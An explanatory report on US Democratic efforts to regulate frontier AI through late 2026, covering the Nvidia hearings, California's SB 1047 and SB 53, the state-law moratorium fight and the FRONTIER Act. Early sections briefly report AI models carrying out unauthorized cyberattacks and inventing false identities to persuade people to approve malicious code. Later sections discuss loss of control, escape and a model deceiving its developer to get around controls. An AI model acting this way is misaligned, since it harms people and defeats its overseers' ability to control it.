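# US Democrats' plans to prevent the worst harms of AI, up to December 2026

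## What Democrats said in December 2026, and how Congress works

The Democratic Party won both houses of the US Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and takes control of them in January 2027. On 4 December 2026 the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) that, after a week of hearings about the chip company Nvidia, the party was turning to how to prevent the worst harms that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause. Democrats argue that AI is developing so fast that Congress has to act.

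Their case rests on how much the technology has changed. Two years ago, according to the Associated Press, most people knew AI as a tool for simple tasks such as looking things up or making pictures. Today's *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them) solve complicated, multi-step problems on their own and write their own internal code. They have also carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, which raises the fear that a future AI could escape human control altogether. In one case from the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, a model made up false identities and tried to talk real people into approving malicious code. An escape is still a prediction, and the documented attacks, which people could detect and stop, are only limited evidence about an incident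 that they could not.

### The Nvidia hearings and Wiener's demands

Nvidia's best chips train and run the leading AI models, and US export rules bar their sale to China. On 1 December members of the House questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Two days later, at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, which the company had long denied, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators of both parties also pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US officials are investigating for smuggling and that denies wrongdoing. They asked, too, about his undisclosed relationship with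 a former Megaspeed executive whom those officials link to a Chinese spy agency. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, said the main questions, apart from the personal ones, were how Huang had spent years raising profits at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

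On the day of the Senate hearing, Scott Wiener connected the Nvidia scandal to AI safety. Wiener, the California state senator who wrote two AI safety bills, one vetoed and one signed, will take Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in the House. At an event in San Francisco, he said the scandal showed why technology companies should not make such decisions alone and why the country needs regulation (Lotz 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*).

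The link is loose, because export controls already exist and chips got around them, whereas Congress has passed no safety rules for frontier models. The hearings do support the narrower point that a company's assurances about itself can stay wrong for years. They are less encouraging about regulators, since Huang told senators that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, and Nvidia didn't stop selling to the firm until June 2025.

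Wiener wants "very strong action" within the first 100 days of the new Congress, which would mean by about the middle of April 2027. "We are running out of time," he said, and a year or two to work things out would be too long. As Lotz lists them, the demands are these:

- a block on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) until strong guardrails exist, and perhaps for good
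- a cap on the computing power, or *compute*, that companies may put into research, development and training, so that more of it goes to products for consumers and to safety research
- "a real regulator"

A month earlier, just after the election, Wiener had given a longer and mostly milder list of measures in an interview with MIT Technology Review. *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the list included whistleblower protections, testing and auditing, a required kill switch (a means of shutting a model down) and a strong federal regulator of the kind Representative Ro Khanna has proposed. Most of those measures would let companies keep building stronger models as long as somebody checks them, whereas the block and the cap would limit the building itself. Wiener had already said in the November interview that "we need to slow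 this down", so in December he mainly added ways to do that rather than changing his mind.

Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, points out that writing the country's first state AI safety law does not guarantee Wiener any power over AI in Congress as a freshman. Given Congress's record with technology companies, Wiener said he was only "cautiously optimistic" that it could rein in the industry.

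### Which harms, and which other worries

Lawmakers repeatedly raise three dangers when they discuss the worst harms of AI. The first is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or reverse. The second is cyberattacks, in which AI finds and exploits weak points in software faster than defenders can repair them. The third is biological weapons. They worry that a model could give someone with little training the expert guidance needed to make a dangerous pathogen.

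AI can help someone make a bioweapon only if that person wants one, so it helps if models refuse dangerous requests and thieves cannot steal them. Filtering users' requests does not prevent loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Cyberattacks can happen with or without malicious intent. A criminal can direct one, but in the incidents that alarmed Congress in the summer, the models went beyond what anyone had asked of them.

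That is possible because frontier models now work as *AI agents*, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a computer. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent with access to a company's servers may act on its own mistake, or on a goal nobody gave it, before anyone reads the log.

Democrats have many other worries about AI, mostly about things already happening to ordinary people. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to protect workers whom AI displaces and halt the building of data centers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Senator Adam Schiff would have AI developers bear more of the electricity costs of large data centers and disclose the copyrighted works they train on, PYMNTS reports. Others want to protect children who use chatbots. These problems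 need different measures from the worst harms. For example, testing models for bioweapons knowledge will not lower power bills, and a rule on chatbots for teenagers would do little about an agent that breaks into a server.

The public may not sort its worries this way. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 91 percent of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The poll shows strong support for doing something but is weak evidence for any particular bill, since a parent worried about a chatbot and a scientist worried about a pathogen would both answer yes. Some remedies also address both kinds of worry. Supporters of a halt to data centers defend it partly because of local costs, but it would also restrict the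 compute available for training frontier models, and Wiener wants to cap that compute for safety reasons.

### Self-improvement, internal use and state law

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with people doing less and less of it. A company takes a step toward this when its model writes some of the code for training the next one. It is much further along if its models also choose the experiments, run them and evaluate the results.

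Lotz reports that Wiener called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control". The two are not strictly the same, because a company could hand its research over to machines and still be able to switch them off. But self-improvement could lead to loss of control if people who no longer do the research stop understanding it well enough to notice problems, and if flawed models pass their flaws on to the next generation they help build. This is plausible, and the case for a block depends on it.

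A block on recursive self-improvement would also need a definition that a court could apply. In early November METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, published a report that many people took as evidence that the AI company Anthropic had already achieved it. Wiener called the report "very concerning". But in Newsroom America's account, the term covers any case in which AI "meaningfully contributes to its own advancement". A law with that wording would probably forbid what leading developers do every day, because their models already write internal code. With a narrower definition, lawmakers would have to say how much of the research people must still do, and inspectors would need a way to measure it.

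They would also have to measure it inside the companies. *Internal deployment* is a company's own use of a model before releasing it to the public, or without releasing it at all. Much of AI regulation borrows from the way governments regulate drugs or aircraft, which focuses on when a product reaches customers. A model that does AI research for its own developer may never reach a customer, so a rule that applies only on release would not cover the activity that Wiener wants to block.

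The remaining term is *preemption*, which happens when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, argued for it in June 2026. The Miami Herald reported that Scalise opposed anything that would hold back innovation in a new technology and wanted federal law to override "bad local policies". Companies also tend to prefer one set of rules to fifty. Against this, Wiener says states serve as laboratories, and Senator Markey's office warned in November 2025 that a ban on state AI laws could stop states from protecting children online, fighting deepfakes and slowing the rise in electricity prices.

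A strict federal law that replaced state laws such as California's could better protect the public from catastrophe, but a weak one would leave people less safe than if Congress had done nothing. Democrats who badly want a federal law may therefore still vote against a weak one.

### How a bill becomes law

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, which then goes to the committee that deals with its subject. Most bills go no further, because the committee's chair decides which ones get a hearing and a vote. The majority party holds the chairs, so the change of majority in January will change who makes those decisions.

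In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. The Democrats sent OpenAI written questions. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can call the hearings and, under their committees' rules, issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear or hand over documents. They don't need the agreement of Republicans or the president.

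No congressional committee is dedicated to AI. The commerce committees handle much of it, the armed services committees deal with its military uses, and Huang appeared before the Senate's banking committee over chip exports. A bill that covers several of these subjects can spend months going from one committee to another. *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 20 November 2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly, and that one senator had proposed a *select committee*, a panel that a chamber sets up for a single subject. Wiener would like a seat on such a committee if Democrats form one. A select committee would gather the expertise in one place, but these committees can often only investigate and recommend. Unless the chamber lets this one send bills to the floor, the existing committees would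 still have to approve whatever it drafted.

A bill needs a simple majority on the House floor, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote. In the Senate, members can debate a bill without limit unless three-fifths of the whole chamber, normally 60 of 100 senators, vote to end debate. A majority party with fewer than 60 seats therefore needs votes from the other party to pass almost any ordinary bill.

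The one large exception is *reconciliation*, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. But every provision in such a bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, and a rule that a company must test its models before release would be unlikely to qualify. Republicans tried to use reconciliation to pass a moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

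Another way around the obstacles is to attach a measure to a *must-pass bill*, which Congress passes every year because the consequences of not doing so are too serious. The usual choice is the defense authorization. Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025) reports that supporters of the moratorium turned to the defense bill that autumn, after President Donald Trump called on Congress to pass a moratorium, and that Jack Reed, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, worked to keep it out. A safety requirement can be attached to a defense bill as easily as a ban on safety requirements, and a member who dislikes the addition must decide whether to vote against the whole military budget policy for the year.

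Once both houses have passed the same text, the bill goes to the president, who can sign it or veto it. If the president does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law, provided Congress is still in session. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation, so every Democratic bill risks a veto. Congress rarely overrides vetoes. It did so once in Trump's first term, on a defense authorization bill.

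All this makes 100 days look short. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but did not expect a law to pass quickly. Hearings could certainly begin within 100 days, and the House could pass a bill.

Each Congress lasts two years, and the present one, the 119th, ends at noon on 3 January 2027. Every bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its author has to introduce it again in the 120th Congress, where it gets a new number and starts over in committee. The deadline does not affect a *discussion draft*, which is bill text that a member publishes for comment before formally introducing it. Democrats who put forward AI bills in November and December 2026, while Republicans still controlled both houses, could therefore expect little before the new year beyond comments, co-sponsors and a text to start from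 in January.

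## 2024 and 2025: California legislates and Congress does not

Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. His office said the models it covered would be substantially more powerful than any that existed then, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

### SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and that computing cost over $100 million. It also covered anyone who *fine-tuned* such a model, meaning trained it further on new data, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. A state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year from 2027.

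The bill was about "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Members of Congress gave a similar list of dangers in 2026.

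The bill required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan that said how it would test for critical harms. The developer had to publish the plan with secrets removed and show the attorney general the full version on request. It had to do more testing before releasing the model or using it for anything besides training and evaluation, and the bill prohibited both if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. As worded, the bill would have covered internal deployment, which was difficult to cover in many later proposals. The plan also had to address the risk that someone could use the model to create another dangerous model, a mild early version of the worry about recursive self-improvement.

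From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, and a senior executive would have signed a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, those limits come to about $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have sued for damages, and a court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan and whether the company had followed it.

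### Who was for it and who was against

Four professors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called the bill the "bare minimum" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They pointed out that no company would need a government agency's permission to train or release a model. Elon Musk also supported the bill, a little reluctantly.

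The companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate frontier models and warned that the bill could drive companies out of the state, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*. Wiener replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered. Google and Meta sent letters of concern, ThePrint reported. Anthropic asked for amendments, and in August Wiener accepted many of them. He dropped a planned agency for frontier models, removed the threat of perjury charges and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm happened. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this.

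Much of the other opposition concerned *open models*, which anyone can download and modify. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*, the Stanford professor Andrew Ng argued that the bill should have regulated harmful uses rather than the technology, and that it would leave researchers with fewer open models to study. The complaint had some basis. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, but the developer also had to take reasonable care over what modified copies might do, which is hard when those copies are on other people's computers.

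Wiener also faced opposition from within his own party. In August 2024, eight House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi called it well-intentioned but ill-informed.

In a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that there was no evidence to support such a restrictive law, because nobody yet had reliable tests or standards for AI safety. They wrote that the government should prevent bioweapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them, and that the whole subject was a matter for Congress. They did like the whistleblower protections and the public reporting.

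They were right that the science was immature. Anthropic largely agreed, but concluded that the law should require companies to have a safety process and let them decide the details. It argued that this would also push companies to develop the science. The argument for waiting for Congress looks weaker, because it depended on Congress acting. Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, and Wiener said it had "passed no major technology regulation since computers used floppy disks", apart from banning TikTok.

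### The veto

According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill passed the Assembly on 28 August with 48 votes. It passed the state Senate the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for where a company used its model, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wrote that any such law needed a better basis in evidence. But he rejected the view that California should leave the matter to the federal government, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

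These objections are not very consistent. If small models are also dangerous, a law should cover more models, whereas the complaint about basic functions is a reason to ask less of the large ones. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (TechRepublic, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). Lofgren praised it and said that Congress and the administration "are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and other California members of Congress, asking them to lead on a national law with the parts of SB 1047 they had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

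### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to study the problem. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener based the new bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

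The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaces the cost of training with the developer's size. Most of the duties fall only on companies with revenue of over $500 million a year. Each of these companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, including how far outsiders took part, and send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks of internal use about every three months.

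Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophe as the law defines it
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

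This is narrow. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's servers, but hurt nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived it in the way the last item describes. SB 1047 would have counted any behavior that no user had requested and that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a violation. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports. Other employees have only California's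 general whistleblower law to rely on, whereas SB 1047 would have protected employees in general, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks.

A large developer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and far less for the biggest.

### What Wiener gave up, and why the second bill passed

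SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability, audits, or identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, and it doesn't create a board to oversee frontier models. Most importantly, it doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. A developer can release a model it has assessed as risky and still comply, as long as it publishes that assessment and follows its own framework.

That is probably the main reason it became law. The bill's sponsors said its demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse it, and Meta called it "a positive step", as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported. But the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet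 opposed the bill, and Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* described a last-ditch campaign against it that cost millions.

The expert report also mattered because it let Newsom sign a bill that followed advice he had requested. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) included a statement of support from the report's three leaders and said the law filled a gap left by the federal government. Newsom's main objection in 2024 did not determine his decision on SB 53, since it focuses at least as much on the largest models and companies as the bill he vetoed did.

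The law lets the attorney general take a company to court for ignoring its own published safety policy, which companies could previously do freely. But a strict policy gives the attorney general more to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer may well prefer a vague one.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whom the law covers, because developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to be over the threshold, and only OpenAI was known to be in the large group, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). California passed another law in 2026, and Newsom issued an order.

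### Washington: a roadmap and a moratorium

Democrats controlled the US Senate in 2023 and 2024, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, set up the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with one other Democrat and two Republicans. In the fall of 2023, the group held nine forums with more than 150 experts, including one forum on guarding against AI risks. In its May 2024 roadmap, the group mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" and asked for money for the government's new AI Safety Institute. Its largest request was at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation. The group left writing laws to the Senate's committees, and no law on frontier models resulted.

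In 2025, with Republicans in charge of both houses, Congress argued mainly about whether states could regulate AI at all. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their tax and spending bill. States that enforced such laws would have risked losing federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). California might therefore have had to choose between that money and SB 53, which was then before the Assembly. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, and White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

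Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws that protect children online. She and Senator Ted Cruz agreed on a compromise, a five-year moratorium with some exemptions, but the deal collapsed during the all-night voting session, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Blackburn then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey on an amendment to remove the moratorium, which passed 99 to 1 on 1 July. Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the ban, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

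The 99-1 vote to remove the moratorium was weaker evidence of support for AI safety than the margin suggests. All 100 senators voted and only Tillis opposed removal, so Cruz must have voted for it, yet by September he wanted to revive the moratorium. Catastrophic risk also had little to do with the vote. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars, and Markey spoke of children and local communities.

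### Jobs first

It had little to do with the Democrats' wider message that year either. In September 2025, Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* described a party focused on workers and economic divides. Khanna said workers should share in the profits if AI made them more productive. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed that technology companies pay for a fund for apprenticeships and retraining, and warned of a future in which ten million people had lost their jobs to AI and had no good alternative. Moderate House Democrats had released a similar strategy for middle-class workers in July.

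The same article charged that Democrats "did little to put guardrails on AI when they had control of Congress". That is a bit unfair for 2021 and 2022, when they last held both houses, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. The charge fits 2023 and 2024 better. The Republican House could have stopped any Senate bill, but Senate Democrats didn't pass one. Lofgren and Eshoo could point to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they helped write, and to fifteen hearings of the House science committee since 2019 in which AI risks were a major subject. That work produced research and voluntary guidance but no requirements for frontier developers.

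### Trump's order of December 2025

Supporters of the moratorium tried again with the defense bill in the autumn. Markey and Warren (2025) asked fellow Senate Democrats to vote against the whole bill if it contained the moratorium, and told them they had "direct control" over the outcome. This was fair, since the bill needed Democratic votes to reach 60. Congress left the moratorium out of the bill.

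Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI laws in December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked through federal agencies. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

Markey answered with a bill to stop the administration from using federal money to carry out the order, and also filed it as an amendment to a Senate spending package. Nine other Democrats and Bernie Sanders co-sponsored it, according to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order*, and Senator Brian Schatz and Representative Don Beyer worked separately to block the order. Many Republicans also thought states should be able to regulate AI while there was no federal standard, but Axios expected few of them to support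 a Democratic bill against Trump. Markey was confident the courts would strike the order down.

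## January to July 2026: the first federal bills and a divided party

In the month Trump signed that order, House Democrats set up a panel to decide what they wanted from a federal law. Some members of Congress didn't wait for it, and by June they had taken two very different approaches. Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wanted to stop companies from building AI data centers until Congress had passed a long list of protections. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts negotiated with a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, and accepted limits on state laws to get federal rules that might pass.

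### The proposal to halt data centers

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on 25 March. Sanders argued in his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that the country could not let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy and of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of surveillance, deepfakes and rising electric bills.

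The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of new AI data centers and upgrades to existing ones. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites of more than 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The halt would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
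- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them
- new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, they create union jobs, and local communities can reject them

One of those laws would also have to declare the halt over. Proof that AI was safe would not be enough to end the halt, because the conditions also cover jobs and power bills. The approval condition is a form of *licensing*, a rule that bars a company from releasing a model until a regulator approves it.

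The bill is an indirect safety measure because the halt would only slow the growth of companies' computing power. Companies could still train and release models in their existing data centers. The bill's conditions also wouldn't bind a later Congress, which could repeal the halt without meeting any of them.

The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and servers to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors wanted to prevent a global race, and without some such rule, construction might move abroad. But the United States itself would not have the required laws when the ban began, and few other countries, if any, would have them, so the ban would at first block nearly all exports of AI hardware. It also could not stop a country that makes its own chips.

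The proposal had few supporters in Congress. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version only on 24 June, with nine cosponsors (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Ocasio-Cortez's office, 2026). The public was more sympathetic. In a March Gallup poll cited by the Miami Herald, 71 percent of people opposed an AI data center in their area, as did 63 percent of Republicans. Still, people can object to a data center near their home without wanting to stop construction everywhere.

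In June, Sanders went further and announced a plan for the federal government to take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. The government's voting shares and board seats would let it block harmful decisions, and the profits could pay for dividends or programs such as Medicare. Trump also said he would talk to AI companies about government stakes. Sanders's plan put him at odds with Representative Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the new House panel. In *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), published by Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, Lieu had listed "pushing government ownership" on technology companies among the Trump policies that House Democrats rejected.

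### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

Trahan and Obernolte published their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. Two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and two more Republicans joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, the 269-page draft also covered AI education, research and the effects of AI on jobs.

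The safety rules closely followed California's SB 53. They had the same revenue threshold for large developers, a similar public framework for managing risk, and nearly the same definition of a catastrophe and deadlines for reporting incidents.

The draft went beyond SB 53 by allowing fines of up to $1 million a day and requiring each large developer to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed to check AI developers. Twice a year, this body would check whether the developer was obeying the rules and whether its framework was good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, would issue the licenses and receive the results. The draft would also have established CAISI in law for the first time and authorized funding of $100 million a year for three years.

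In exchange, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people and businesses used AI. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

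California would have kept most of what SB 53 already required, and residents of states without such a law would have gained a good deal. But no state could have gone further. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake". Preemption would have lasted three years, a short time for a federal law but a long one in AI. ChatGPT was about six months old three years before the draft came out. CAISI's authority would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, so the federal system could have lost part of its power just as the states regained theirs.

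Carson's group had started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft appeared. The labor federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed its attention to loss of control but didn't think it justified overriding the states. The technology trade group NetChoice broadly supported the effort but disliked its "aggressive auditing regime". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, despite opposition from industry, labor and civil society.

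Trahan presented her proposal as a balanced way to meet the threats from AI "without smothering American innovation". That could be read as a criticism of Sanders's approach, but neither attacked the other by name when announcing their proposals. The House Democrats' own panel openly attacked Trahan.

### The House Democratic panel

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy on 9 December 2025, complaining that Republicans had abandoned an earlier bipartisan task force. Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina lead it. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone are also co-chairs because they are the top Democrats on the science committee and the energy and commerce committee. They would normally be in line to chair those committees in January, so the panel's views matter more than those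 of most party working groups.

One of the commission's tasks was to write the party's legislative agenda on AI, according to *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. It spent the following months consulting. In March, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) wrote to the co-chairs about the framework they were developing. Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer spent two days in May meeting researchers, students and labor experts in the San Francisco Bay Area.

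On the day Trahan and Obernolte published their draft, the three leaders of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected it. They wrote in their *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". That was harsh, given that Trahan and Obernolte had asked for comments. The statement did not mention preemption or any other provision, and it offered no alternative.

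Lieu was more conciliatory a few days later. In Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Lieu said that the panel spoke for itself, not for the party's leaders, and agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent. But Lieu said a bill needed the support of members and outside groups, which Trahan's did not have. It also lacked the backing of Republican leaders. Steve Scalise planned to look to Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the energy and commerce committee, rather than to Obernolte for AI legislation.

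Lieu also promised that the panel would have a framework to propose to Jeffries "by the end of the year". There was no public sign of one by early December 2026, though the deadline had not yet passed. Because the framework was meant for Jeffries, the panel may have been sharing drafts privately. Democrats went through the election without a published party plan for frontier models.

### The FRONTIER Act

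On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), cosponsored by Trahan and the other four members behind the June draft. It kept the rules for frontier models and dropped the parts on education and jobs.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 53. It sorts them into three tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the lower tiers.

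| Tier | Size over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an independent verification organization for continuous assessment |

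The industry calls the reports on new models *model cards*. They would describe a model's intended uses, the restrictions on it, the results of any catastrophic risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in those assessments.

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company that promised very little could pass easily. An independent verification organization would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough. It would have access to unredacted records and would report to the government at least every six months.

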